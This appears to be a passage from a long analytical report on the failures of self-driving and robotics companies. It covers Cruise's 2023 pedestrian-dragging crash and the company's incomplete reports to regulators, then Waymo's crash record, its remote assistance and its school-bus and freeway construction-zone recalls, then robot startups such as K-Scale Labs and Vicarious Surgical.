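Cruise got further than the other three. General Motors (GM) bought it in 2016 for at least $1 billion, according to ABC News' *GM to retreat from robotaxis and stop funding its Cruise autonomous vehicle*, and once planned for it to bring in $1 billion in annual revenue by 2025. Cruise opened a driverless ride service in San Francisco in September 2021 and began charging for rides in June 2022. By its own count, its cars drove more than five million miles before one injured a pedestrian.

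On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Nissan's driver fled. Cruise (2024) later published two reports it had commissioned, one by the engineering consultancy Exponent, which reconstructed the car's behaviour, and one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which examined what the company told officials. In its timeline, Exponent counts from the moment the Cruise car touched the woman.

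| Seconds from contact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at about 22 mph. The Cruise car, at 17.6 mph, has tracked both, but its software does not plan for a collision between them. |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane. This is the last moment at which braking could prevent contact. |
| −0.3 | The software correctly classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time. |
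| −0.25 | The software registers occupied space ahead and begins to brake and steer right. |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph. The software registers a collision but places it at the side of the car. |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 | The car stops. |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over, with the woman underneath. |
| 5.8 | The wheel-speed readings no longer agree. The software registers a fault and orders an immediate stop. |
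| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. |

The software placed the collision at the side because the car's lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance, detected only the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. It therefore rated the collision as milder. Cruise had designed the car to make an emergency stop after a serious collision, but to pull over to the outermost lane after a milder one to avoid blocking traffic. The car was already in the outermost lane and should not have needed to pull over, but Cruise's map mislabelled the lane's edge.

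Exponent concluded that the car's mistaken detection of a side impact was the root cause of the dragging and that the map error contributed. The car also lost track of whether the object was a pedestrian, but this didn't change what it did after the impact, because Cruise's software responded the same way to every object that was not a vehicle. Exponent found no broken hardware or faulty software. The car did what its designers had specified for a minor side collision, and nothing in the design checked whether someone was underneath. It finally stopped because of the mismatch between its wheels.

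Exponent judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too. But an alert human would have known that something had happened and would not have driven on without looking, so the self-driving car handled the aftermath worse than a person would have.

Cruise supplied the data behind these findings and paid for them. Stanford CIS (2024), from the university's Center for Internet and Society, described Exponent as known for working with defendants and criticised the heavy redactions, which cover most of the account of how the software processed the collision. Still, bias in Cruise's favour is unlikely to have produced such an unfavourable main conclusion.

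### What Cruise told its regulators

At 3:45 the next morning, an engineer posted about the dragging on an internal channel. According to Quinn Emanuel, more than 100 employees knew about it before Cruise briefed officials later that day. The briefers planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". In three of the meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it clearly and in full, and nobody from Cruise described the dragging aloud. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed their car for the first collision, and they showed journalists a clip that ended just before the Cruise car hit the woman.

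The written reports were also incomplete. Cruise had to describe the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, within one day and again within ten days. The Products Liability Law Reporter notes that neither report mentioned the dragging, which Cruise disclosed in an updated report the following month. Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video on 3 October.

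California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, and the company soon halted driverless operations nationwide. It recalled all 950 of its cars to update the software. Kyle Vogt, its co-founder and chief executive, resigned. Nine other executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

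Quinn Emanuel, a law firm whose clients were Cruise and GM, interviewed 88 current or former Cruise staff and contractors but no regulators. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence did not establish that anyone had set out to mislead them. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, announced this in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The charge concerned the written report, so the law firm may have been right that the briefers meant the video to be seen. But on intent, Cruise's later admission deserves more weight than a review the company commissioned.

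Cruise's fines totaled only about $2.1 million, or 0.02% of the money it had absorbed. It paid $500,000 in the criminal case and $1.5 million to NHTSA, Newsday reported. According to Fortune (2024), it also faced a possible $1.5 million fine from California's utilities commission and offered $75,000. It settled for $112,500. Losing the permit hurt far more, because Cruise kept spending without a driverless service to sell.

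### Remote help and GM's exit

The suspension also drew attention to how many people supported the cars. In November 2023, Vogt said that remote assistants were helping Cruise's cars for 2% to 4% of their driving time, with a session every four to five miles. If the cars averaged 12 mph, a session lasted between 24 seconds and a minute. Vogt said many sessions were quick confirmations that the car could proceed, and that reducing the sessions further would save little.

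The New York Times reported a less favorable figure of 1.5 operations workers per car. Both accounts can be true, because remote assistance is only part of the work. If cars need help for 2% to 4% of driving time, one assistant who was always busy could cover 25 to 50 of them, but a fleet also needs people to clean, charge, repair and retrieve its vehicles. The total number of workers per car mattered more to GM's finances, because a robotaxi company saves no money by removing drivers if it spends their wages on support staff.

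Cruise's remote assistants did not prevent the dragging either. According to Cruise's notes, one saw the woman flung onto the car and could "see and hear the bumps", while another saw that the car was already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either assistant to confirm this. Less than nine seconds passed between the impact and the final stop, so a remote assistant had very little time to understand the scene and act.

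On 10 December 2024, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work, citing the "considerable time and resources" needed to reach scale and an increasingly competitive market. *GM to Stop Robotaxi Development Work and Focus on Super Cruise* (Rivard, 2024) puts spending on Cruise since 2016 at more than $10 billion. GM moved Cruise's engineers onto driver assistance for its own cars and expected to save over $1 billion a year. A GM executive quoted by S&P Global welcomed being free of "the complexity of building and operating a robotaxi business".

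GM did not list the collision among its reasons, but the collision and the way Cruise reported it had helped create the competition that GM described. Cruise had by then gone more than a year without carrying passengers in driverless cars, while Waymo kept expanding.

### Embark, TuSimple and Ghost Autonomy

Three other companies failed in the same period. Embark, a self-driving truck developer, went public in 2021 at a valuation of about $5 billion and sold itself in 2023 for about $71 million. TuSimple drove a truck about 80 miles across Arizona in December 2021 with nobody aboard. After a crash, boardroom fights and federal inquiries into its dealings with a Chinese-backed start-up, it left the American market and turned to AI for animation and video games. Ghost Autonomy, which made driving software for consumer cars, raised about $220 million and closed in April 2024, citing the funding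 climate and an uncertain path to profit.

### Sorting the causes

Rare events explain less of these failures than one might expect. The woman in Tempe was doing something Uber's safety drivers saw all the time, and reviewing their takeovers systematically would probably have exposed the gap. The San Francisco collision was unusual, and nothing like it had happened in five million miles. But Cruise's engineers could have found the weakness beforehand by asking what the car would do if it hit something and misjudged the point of impact.

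Lost trust did the most damage at Cruise. Quinn Emanuel called the permit suspension a self-inflicted wound, implying that a full account on the first day would have saved the service. It might have, but the state also considered the cars a danger to the public, and the dragging would have looked bad however Cruise had described it. Stanford CIS objected to Cruise's talk of "rebuilding" trust because the word assumed that Cruise had earned trust in the first place. On that view, Cruise's failure to disclose only revealed how little the public had been able to check.

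Argo closed because of the cost of reaching scale, and Cruise may have closed for the same reason. Ford and GM could both have kept funding them, but driver assistance offered a quicker return. That was reason enough to stop even if they expected their driverless cars to work. Starsky and Ghost could not choose to continue, because they depended on investors who had turned against the whole field.

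When a self-driving company runs out of capital, reliability problems are often the cause. GM's expected saving implies that Cruise's robotaxi work was costing it more than $1 billion a year. If that spending had stayed constant, each further nine of reliability would have cost GM roughly $2 billion at Karpathy's pace and $10 billion at Brooks's. An owner who believed the lower figure could reasonably have continued, while one who believed the higher figure had good reason to stop, even if they agreed on how well the cars drove at the time.

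## How do the surviving driverless services work, and where do they still fail?

Alphabet kept paying for Waymo while Uber, Ford and General Motors gave up on their own driverless cars. Waymo now runs about 4,500 cars and gives more than half a million rides a week (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). Aguilar Prieto counts 13 operating areas (*Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026), while Potter counts 15 metropolitan areas (*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

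California makes Waymo file quarterly data, so outsiders know most about the service there. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September, 50% more than a year earlier. In the third quarter, though, the cars had no passenger for 47.9% of their miles, up from 41.1% in the second. These empty miles make it harder to turn a profit, but they aren't a failure of the technology, since human taxis also drive empty between fares.

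### The crash record

Waymo's latest comparison with human drivers covers its 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that seriously injured or killed anyone. The 95% figure is based on about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. Six crashes would still have been a 90% reduction, so the difference is large even though the exact percentage is uncertain.

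Waymo's researchers built the human benchmark from police crash records and mileage in the counties where the cars operate. They counted only passenger vehicles, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. These choices matter because their human injury crash rate for San Francisco is more than three times their rate for Phoenix. They also raised the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

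The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, addressed the reporting problem by filtering the robotaxi data. For *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), it reviewed robotaxi crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and removed crashes that an ordinary driver would probably not have reported. That left 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure despite the different method, though both analyses relied on crash reports and mileage that Waymo supplied.

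The IIHS results varied by city. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 4% higher in Austin, where the cars had driven only about 555,000 miles, according to Collision Repair Mag.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's total mixes old software with new, a familiar objection. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Waymo can answer that its human benchmark comes from the same places, which makes the comparison fair for the present service but provides no evidence about rural roads or snow. IIHS complains that, unlike Waymo, other companies don't volunteer their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

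### How Waymo widened its operating domain

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and took 11 years to open a driverless service to the public, in Phoenix. It expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. Automotive Fleet reported that when Waymo prepared to test without drivers in California in 2018, it limited the tests to parts of five neighbouring towns and said it would widen the area as it gained confidence. It did not offer the public driverless rides on freeways until November 2025. In August 2026, California's utilities commission approved an expansion of the service to 18 counties.

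Few companies had the money to go this slowly. Starsky lasted about five years. According to the California State Assembly, 36 companies have permits to test self-driving cars in the state with a driver aboard, down from a peak of 58, and only three have ever received a permit to deploy them without a driver.

Waymo also narrows the conditions its cars drive in when it finds a problem. According to NHTSA, after trouble with flooded roads in spring 2026, the company tightened its cars' weather limits and updated their maps while its engineers worked on a permanent fix. Detailed maps make driving easier because the software has less to work out, but they help less where a road crew has just moved the lanes.

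A Waymo car that loses contact with its remote staff should reach a "minimal risk condition", typically by pulling off the road. This fallback lets the company run cars without a safety driver even though phone networks sometimes fail, but it works only if the car can find a safe place to stop by itself.

### Advice from a distance

When Waymo's software can't determine how a car should proceed, it can send a question to a remote assistant. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), assistants don't watch the cars continuously, and the software can reject their answers. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one per 43. Since it takes four or five people to fill one post around the clock, Waymo probably employed about 300 assistants, or one for every ten cars. Cruise reportedly had far more workers per car, at 1.5, but that figure included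 other operations staff.

Delay also matters less when people advise a car remotely than when they steer it. Messages take about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and Waymo's American centres, and about 250 milliseconds for those abroad. A car doing 30 mph covers 11 feet in a quarter of a second, so someone steering it remotely would be reacting to an old picture. Someone answering a question about a stopped car would hardly notice the delay.

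The California data include a partial count of how often the cars get remote help. Hubbard reports 161,824 stops with remote assistance in the third quarter, or about one every 200 miles. Cruise's cars had a remote assistance session every four or five miles in 2023, but the two figures may not be comparable, because a car can also receive advice without stopping. Waymo has argued to the state that its cars did not always need the help they received during a stop.

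A rough calculation suggests that the count leaves out much of the assistants' work. Waymo's cars were driving about four million miles a week in February. At California's rate, they would make about 20,000 such stops a week. Seventy assistants on duty at all times work nearly 12,000 hours a week in total, or 36 minutes per stop. Either the assistants do much more than help stopped cars, or Waymo keeps many of them free for surges.

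One assistant per 43 cars is enough only if few cars need help at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights over a wide area. Waymo had programmed its cars to request confirmation at dark lights, so the requests piled up and cars stood waiting in the road. A Waymo representative told the utilities commission that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", but would not say how many cars had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo later gave the commission its data on the stoppages.

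### The Markey investigation

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions about remote assistance to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven refused to say how often people intervene, according to the resulting report from his office, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The report argues that the public can't judge how autonomous the cars are without that number.

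Knowing how often a car asks for help would be useful, but the figure would be hard to interpret by itself. A cautious car may ask more often than a reckless one, and Waymo's engineers deliberately built in requests for help at dark traffic lights. To judge dependability, an outsider would also need to know what the car would have done without an answer. California has since addressed part of the problem. According to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*, the state's 2026 rules require companies to report system failures and immobilised vehicles, and set training and licensing standards for remote staff.

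Markey's office found that Waymo was the only one of the seven companies with assistants abroad, including in the Philippines. Half of Waymo's assistants work overseas, and they need a local driving licence but not an American one. Waymo replied that network quality matters more than distance. But according to the report, Waymo's delay is two-thirds longer for overseas assistants than for domestic ones, though both delays are short for a worker who only gives advice.

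Tesla told the senator that its remote staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 mph. This is teleoperation, where delay matters more. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 10 mph moves about four feet in that time, so the speed limit reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Tesla did not say how long its own delay is.

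### Who is in the other companies' vehicles?

Tesla uses the name "Robotaxi" for different services in California and Texas. In California it holds the kind of permit that limousine firms use, which does not require the safety reports that Waymo files. A state official said in March 2026 that Tesla "is not operating an autonomous vehicle service" there, according to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*. Customers there therefore ride with a human driver who uses driver assistance. In Texas, it is unclear how many of Tesla's 10 million autonomous miles its cars drove with nobody aboard to step in.

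Aurora, which took over Uber's self-driving unit, began hauling freight in Texas without a driver in May 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, Paccar, though it said the software still did all the driving. That arrangement may have changed since. In 2026, ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* still described Aurora as testing trucks in Texas. Aurora did not tell Markey's office how often it used remote help or how long the delay was. Much less public evidence exists about its reliability than about Waymo's.

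Zoox, which builds its own robotaxis, began charging for rides in Las Vegas in August 2026, while its rides in San Francisco were still free. It told Markey that its vehicles would not act on remote guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Waymo gave a similar assurance, although one of its cars had already followed such guidance.

### The school bus in Austin

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a failure in Austin. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on a five-lane street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. The car sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" and an assistant in Michigan answered "No". The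 car then drove past the bus while the arms were still out, but didn't hit anyone.

Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally that morning, but the car had already stopped correctly, and human advice made its behaviour worse. Markey's office asked whether the assistant lacked an American licence or was looking at an outdated picture. Neither seems likely, because Waymo's exception on licences applies to staff abroad, and a delay of a fraction of a second would not hide stop arms that were already out. The assistant more likely made a mistake, but that doesn't explain why the software accepted the answer.

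Waymo had recalled 3,067 cars the month before for a closely related fault. After stopping for a school bus, the cars would set off again while the bus was still signalling, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Such a recall usually means new software, which Waymo can install without removing the cars from its fleet. The update evidently didn't prevent a car from doing the same thing when a person approved it. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reported that another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin on 25 March. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, also concluded that the recall had not fully solved the problem. Buses pick up children on ordinary streets every school day, so engineers had plenty of examples to learn from.

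### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo's cars have also had trouble with freeway construction zones. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking off a closed lane. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains Waymo's own account, the software may have failed to recognise the construction zones, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

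Waymo stopped freeway driving and recalled 3,871 cars to update their software. The update made the cars better at recognising construction zones, gave those zones higher priority relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made more remote help available for cars that entered one anyway. It began returning to freeways on 25 June and finished updating the cars four days later. It gradually restored freeway rides for passengers from late July.

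Despite the remedy, Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 6 November, a car also tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic in San Francisco by briefly driving onto the shoulder. Waymo updated its software that day to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but three more drove into a coned-off construction zone on 9 November, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

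On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere else, though it still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. On 19 November it filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its entire fleet. One concerned closed freeway lanes and the other intersections where police direct traffic by hand, because cars had failed to stay stopped when an officer signalled. Waymo had fixed the intersection problem before it filed, but at the end of November the only remedy for closed lanes was to stay off freeways.

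Waymo said that the recent incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, which is relevant evidence. But its description of them as "largely isolated" is hard to accept after 24 entries in seven months, with two software updates and a long pause in between.

### A good average and a repeated failure

Waymo's low crash rate is compatible with these failures. An average over all miles weights each situation by how often it occurs, and closed freeway lanes make up very little of a robotaxi's driving. At about 200 million miles a year, the fleet would have driven roughly 117 million miles between early April and early November, or nearly five million for each entry. None of the entries caused a crash, so the crash comparison included none of them. Waymo and IIHS also left freeways out of their human benchmarks, so even a record of zero crashes would not have shown whether the cars were safe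 there.

The public record doesn't show how many closed lanes the cars handled correctly. If a car came to a closed lane every 50,000 miles on average, it entered about one in a hundred of them, but if it came to one every 500,000 miles, it entered one in ten. The number of entries per mile would be the same in both cases.

The danger to road workers could be substantial without changing the average much. At Waymo's usual rate, its cars would have had about one serious-injury crash over those seven months, compared with about 25 for human drivers. If each of the 24 entries had a one-in-100 chance of causing a serious injury, together they would have added about a quarter of a crash, and Waymo's cars would still look about 94% safer. But the added risk would fall almost entirely on the few people working on foot beside fast traffic. The state cited their presence as a reason for its order,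 and it was right to consider that risk separately.

Cars that share software also tend to repeat each other's mistakes. A human driver who misreads a row of cones usually doesn't affect how the next driver reads them, but seven Waymo cars made that mistake on a single day. Shared software also allows quick updates, and Waymo updated all 3,871 cars within two weeks in June. But the update only helps if it works in the next construction zone, where the cones and signs may be laid out differently.

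Before driverless cars return to freeways, California wants evidence that they can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. To provide it, Waymo will need to count failures per closed lane encountered. To be 95% confident that a car enters fewer than one closed lane in a thousand, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without a failure. If cars encountered one closed lane every 50,000 miles, that would take 150 million miles of ordinary driving. Waymo can gather those encounters much sooner by deliberately sending cars with specialists aboard to construction zones, and by building closures on test tracks and in simulation, provided those closures resemble real ones.

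## Why did robot makers with working prototypes fail?

A robot startup can run out of cash even with a working prototype, because it usually has to develop the machine as well as the software and then find the money to manufacture it. Waymo, by contrast, installs its software in cars that established manufacturers build.

### K-Scale Labs

K-Scale Labs, a Californian start-up with about ten employees, designed a humanoid robot that walked on two legs and published the designs for anyone to use. According to the notes to Mo's talk *Your Personal Open-Source Humanoid Robot for $8,999* (2025), the company had taken more than 130 preorders worth $2 million and delivered five robots to customers by October 2025. In November it closed and told customers it would refund their deposits. Two other robot makers, 1X Technologies and The Bot Company, had discussed buying it, but neither did.

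Benjamin Bolte, the chief executive, gave financial reasons for the closure. He told investors in an email that about $400,000 was left and that he had failed to raise another $10 million to $15 million, according to the Taiwanese news site 鉅亨網 (2025). He also said that the costs per robot "don't make sense" without a lot of capital (Nico, 2025, in *The Open-Source Robot*). For example, $2 million of tooling would add about $15,000 to the cost of each robot if the company made 130, which is roughly a robot's whole price, but only $200 if it made 10,000.

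Preorders don't solve the problem of funding production, because the company has to build the robots before it can collect most of the money. Lily Robotics, which was developing a camera drone, had $34 million in preorders when it shut down in January 2017. It could not find the money to manufacture the drone (Quittner, 2017, *Drone Startup Abruptly Shuts Down Despite $34 Million in Pre-Orders*).

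Rui Xu, K-Scale's chief operating officer, put more weight on engineering. In *6 lessons I learned watching a robotics startup die from the inside*, Xu (2026) describes a long dispute over whether to fit end stops, pieces of metal that keep a joint from turning too far. Opponents argued that end stops added cost and weight, and that the AI model controlling the robot should learn the limits itself. This argument fit K-Scale Labs' claim in its launch pitch, *Open-source humanoid robots for everyone*, that general methods using more computation win in the end.

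Xu replied that end stops exist for the 0.01% of cases where the model is wrong. If a controller sends 50 commands a second and 99.99% of them are right, it sends a bad one every 200 seconds. Most bad commands would do no harm, but a joint that goes past its limit at full force can break the robot or injure someone.

Xu thinks the company's biggest mistake was getting stuck on walking. After months of work, the robot still wasn't walking properly when competitors released their demos and the company missed its chance to raise money. To meet deadlines that kept slipping by a week, engineers installed sensors without calibrating them and used AI-written code without reviewing it properly, and then the demo failed again. The company had also started with no manufacturers, payment terms or quality checks.

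The two explanations are compatible, because Bolte describes what ended the company and Xu describes part of the reason investors had so little evidence to judge it by. Bolte, though, had also expected enthusiasm for larger humanoid companies to spread to his own. Another $10 million would have paid for tooling, but K-Scale would then have been mass-producing a robot that did not yet walk well. Xu admits to underestimating the walking problem along with everyone else, and accepting some of the blame makes the account more credible than one that blamed only colleagues.

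### Vicarious Surgical

Vicarious Surgical spent 12 years and about $300 million on a robot for abdominal surgery but could not finish it, even though the robot did not need to make decisions. A surgeon controlled its two arms, which entered the patient through a small cut.

On 13 May 2026 the company announced a successful one-day test. Its chief medical officer, Barry Greene, performed two types of hernia repair in a row on a synthetic abdomen, and the system ran for several hours, according to *又一家美国机器人公司，破产了，曾融资20亿* (钟, 2026). Shareholders voted to liquidate the company on 21 July.

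The test was an achievement, but a synthetic abdomen doesn't bleed or breathe, and one of the company's founders was operating. Vicarious had also not reached a design freeze, when a company stops changing a device so that its safety tests apply to the product it will sell. It would then have had to build units by its final manufacturing process, test their sterility, electrical safety and software, and then run a trial on patients and apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator. The FDA had designated the robot a "breakthrough device", which brings closer contact with reviewers and a faster review but is not an approval.

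Vicarious once planned its first clinical trial for 2024 and its application for the end of 2025, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅's *融资20亿，一家机器人宣布破产* (2026). By 2026 it hoped only to freeze the design by the end of that year. If the later steps had taken as long as it first planned, it could not have applied before about 2028. Even at its reduced spending of just under $20 million a year, waiting until then would have cost close to $40 million, not counting the extra cost of a trial.

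The company had nearly $3.7 million in cash at the end of March, according to its securities filing, quoted by MedTech Dive. That was enough for about ten weeks. The New York Stock Exchange had already suspended trading in its shares on 3 March because its average market value had fallen below $15 million (NYSE (2026)). The company was therefore almost out of money when it ran the test, and even the best result on a synthetic abdomen would have left the device at least two years from sale.

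虎嗅 also argues that the arms were so complex that the company would have struggled to make them consistently, and that two arms were too few for many operations. If so, more money might only have delayed the closure.

### Everyday Robots and Rethink Robotics

Everyday Robots had a far richer owner, Alphabet. It built wheeled, one-armed robots that sorted waste and wiped tables in Google's offices, and Alphabet closed it in early 2023 while cutting costs. Hans Peter Brondmo, who led the project, wrote about it in *Inside Google's 7-Year Mission to Give AI a Robot Body*, a 2024 WIRED article. He had come to believe that many thousands of robots, perhaps millions, would have to work in the real world to collect enough data for learned models to do more than narrow tasks. By that estimate, a fleet of a hundred or so office robots was far too small.

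Rethink Robotics, which Rodney Brooks co-founded in 2008, sold a robot that could do what the company demonstrated, but too few factories needed its mix of safety and precision. The two-armed robot, Baxter, went on sale in 2012 for about $22,000, and factory workers could teach it a job by moving its arms. Springs in the joints made Baxter safer to work beside but also less precise, which ruled out many factory jobs. Rethink followed it with a more precise one-armed robot, Sawyer, but sales stayed too low, and the company closed in October 2018 after a buyer pulled out.

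Some robot makers close for reasons unrelated to the robot. Unbounded Robotics stopped selling its mobile robot because its spin-off agreement with its parent, Willow Garage, prevented it from raising investment, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Unbounded Robotics to Shut Down*.

### What is particular to physical machines

Unlike copies of a program, robots built to the same design vary, so software that works on the prototype may fail on the fifth robot off the line. A humanoid's actuators, the motor units that move its joints, have to be strong, precise and consistent. Xu warns that if one is slightly out of specification, the robot walks badly or falls. Such actuators are harder to mass-produce than hoverboard motors, which only have to spin. People at K-Scale liked to compare humanoids to hoverboards, which became cheap once Chinese factories mass-produced them.

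Robots also wear out, which a short demonstration won't reveal. Gears loosen and grippers hold less firmly, so a success rate measured on a new machine may no longer be accurate a year later.

Contact with objects causes further trouble. A camera may show an object between a gripper's fingers even when the grip is not secure, and a robot that recovers a dropped object may pick it up at an angle that prevents it from putting the object down properly. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), by the AutoLab research group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, discusses both problems and reports how well a real robot recovered from failures while making filter coffee. After failures at two steps involving the filter, the robot's basic model succeeded on only 14% of retries at one step and 8% at the other, as a robot that simply tries again tends to repeat the mistake. The group then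 added a small module that took account of what had just happened, which let the robot change its approach and raised the rates to 94% and 82%.

Physical mistakes can also be expensive or impossible to undo, and physical tests are slow. AutoLab ran 1,000 simulated household tasks in 18 hours, but making the coffee once takes about four minutes. The 3,000 or so failure-free runs needed to show 99.9% reliability would therefore take 200 continuous hours, plus the time a person spends cleaning up and resetting the equipment.

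A company can avoid much of this by controlling the robot's surroundings. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) found that robots pick items in real warehouses with over 99% reliability. Amazon's Vulcan robot, one of its examples, works in an area without people and calls for a person when it can't handle an item.

### Do robots succeed at 89% of tasks in simulation and 12% in homes?

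Several accounts of household robots present two simulation results as a comparison between real homes and simulation. 虎嗅, for example, reports that humanoids succeed at 12.4% of 1,000 household tasks in real homes, compared with 89.4% in simulation. It attributes the figures to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which contains both.

The 89.4% is the average success rate of a method called EquAct on 18 short tasks, such as picking up or stacking objects, after 100 demonstrations of each. The 12.4% is the share of tasks that the winning team, Robot Learning Collective, completed in full in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest in which a simulated two-armed robot did household tasks that took a person between six and seven minutes on average. The contest used 50 tasks from a collection of 1,000. Stanford HAI helped spread the mistake by describing the result as success on 12%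 of "real household tasks" in its own summary of the report, Stanford HAI (2026).

The figures compare different systems on short and long tasks, and they don't measure how robots perform outside the simulator. Task length alone could explain most of the gap. A robot that succeeded at 89.4% of short steps would complete 19 in a row about 12% of the time if its errors were independent. The errors probably weren't independent, since the winning team nearly solved some tasks and failed others in all ten trials.

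The 12.4% is also out of date. The 2026 contest had 100 tasks in seven simulated homes, up from three, and gave robots less time relative to how long a person takes. He, Ye and colleagues (2026) report in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* that the second-placed team still completed 41.2%.

| System | Where | Tasks | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EquAct, by January 2026 | Simulation | 18 short tasks | 89.4% |
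| Robot Learning Collective, 2025 | Simulation | 50 household jobs | 12.4% |
| He and colleagues, 2026 | Simulation | 100 household jobs | 41.2% |
| AutoLab's full system, 2026 | Simulation | 100 household jobs | 45.4% |
| AutoLab's basic model, 2026 | Real robots | 12 tabletop tasks | 57.9% |

AutoLab's 45.4% success rate was measured on the contest's public test cases, while He and colleagues' result was measured on hidden ones. AutoLab's system succeeded at least once in ten attempts on 88 of the 100 jobs, so its makers could have filmed a successful demonstration of each of those 88 jobs with a system that fails more than half the time.

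The last row shows that the same basic model can control a real robot, but these tasks were easier than a full household job, so the table doesn't measure how much performance drops between simulation and reality. Evidence from real homes is patchier. Rivière and Denain judged that folding laundry and tidying were closest to ready, because robots had done both in unfamiliar homes. They found little evidence that robots could do other household tasks in new surroundings.

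### Humanoid robots in late 2026

Manufacturers can now build humanoids in quantity. Stanford HAI reports that the Chinese company AgiBot has made about 10,000 robots, and that its rival Unitree sells a humanoid from $4,900. According to 虎嗅, most robots go to laboratories, universities, exhibition stands and centres that collect training data, and only a minority work on production lines. Shipments are therefore evidence of a market for humanoids, but little evidence that the robots can work unattended.

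In one of the better-documented factory trials, a robot from the American company Figure loaded more than 90,000 parts over 11 months at BMW's plant in South Carolina. It ran for about 1,250 hours, or roughly five hours per working day, and loaded a part every 50 seconds on average. The trial is much stronger evidence of dependability than a video, but it covered only one repeated job in a fixed place.

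Boston Dynamics, known for videos of robots that dance and do acrobatics, has had more trouble with production. It unveiled the factory version of its Atlas humanoid in January 2026, and in May it was reportedly making only four a month (Pearl, 2026, *Amid Its Big Humanoid Robot Rollout*). The company plans to make 30,000 humanoids by 2028, most of them for the factories of its owner, Hyundai, and Hyundai's affiliate Kia. Outside experts estimate that an Atlas costs $130,000 to $140,000 to build, and they expect the cost to fall to $30,000 only after 50,000 have been built.

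Boston Dynamics postponed its stock market listing in September because of financial and technical difficulties, according to Infox.ru's *Boston Dynamics отложила IPO из-за убытков и проблем с Atlas* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. Its Atlas robot had not yet entered mass production or commercial use. A fund manager quoted in the article said that a robot's ability to dance did not show that it was ready for factory work, and that teaching it to carry heavy loads safely was harder.

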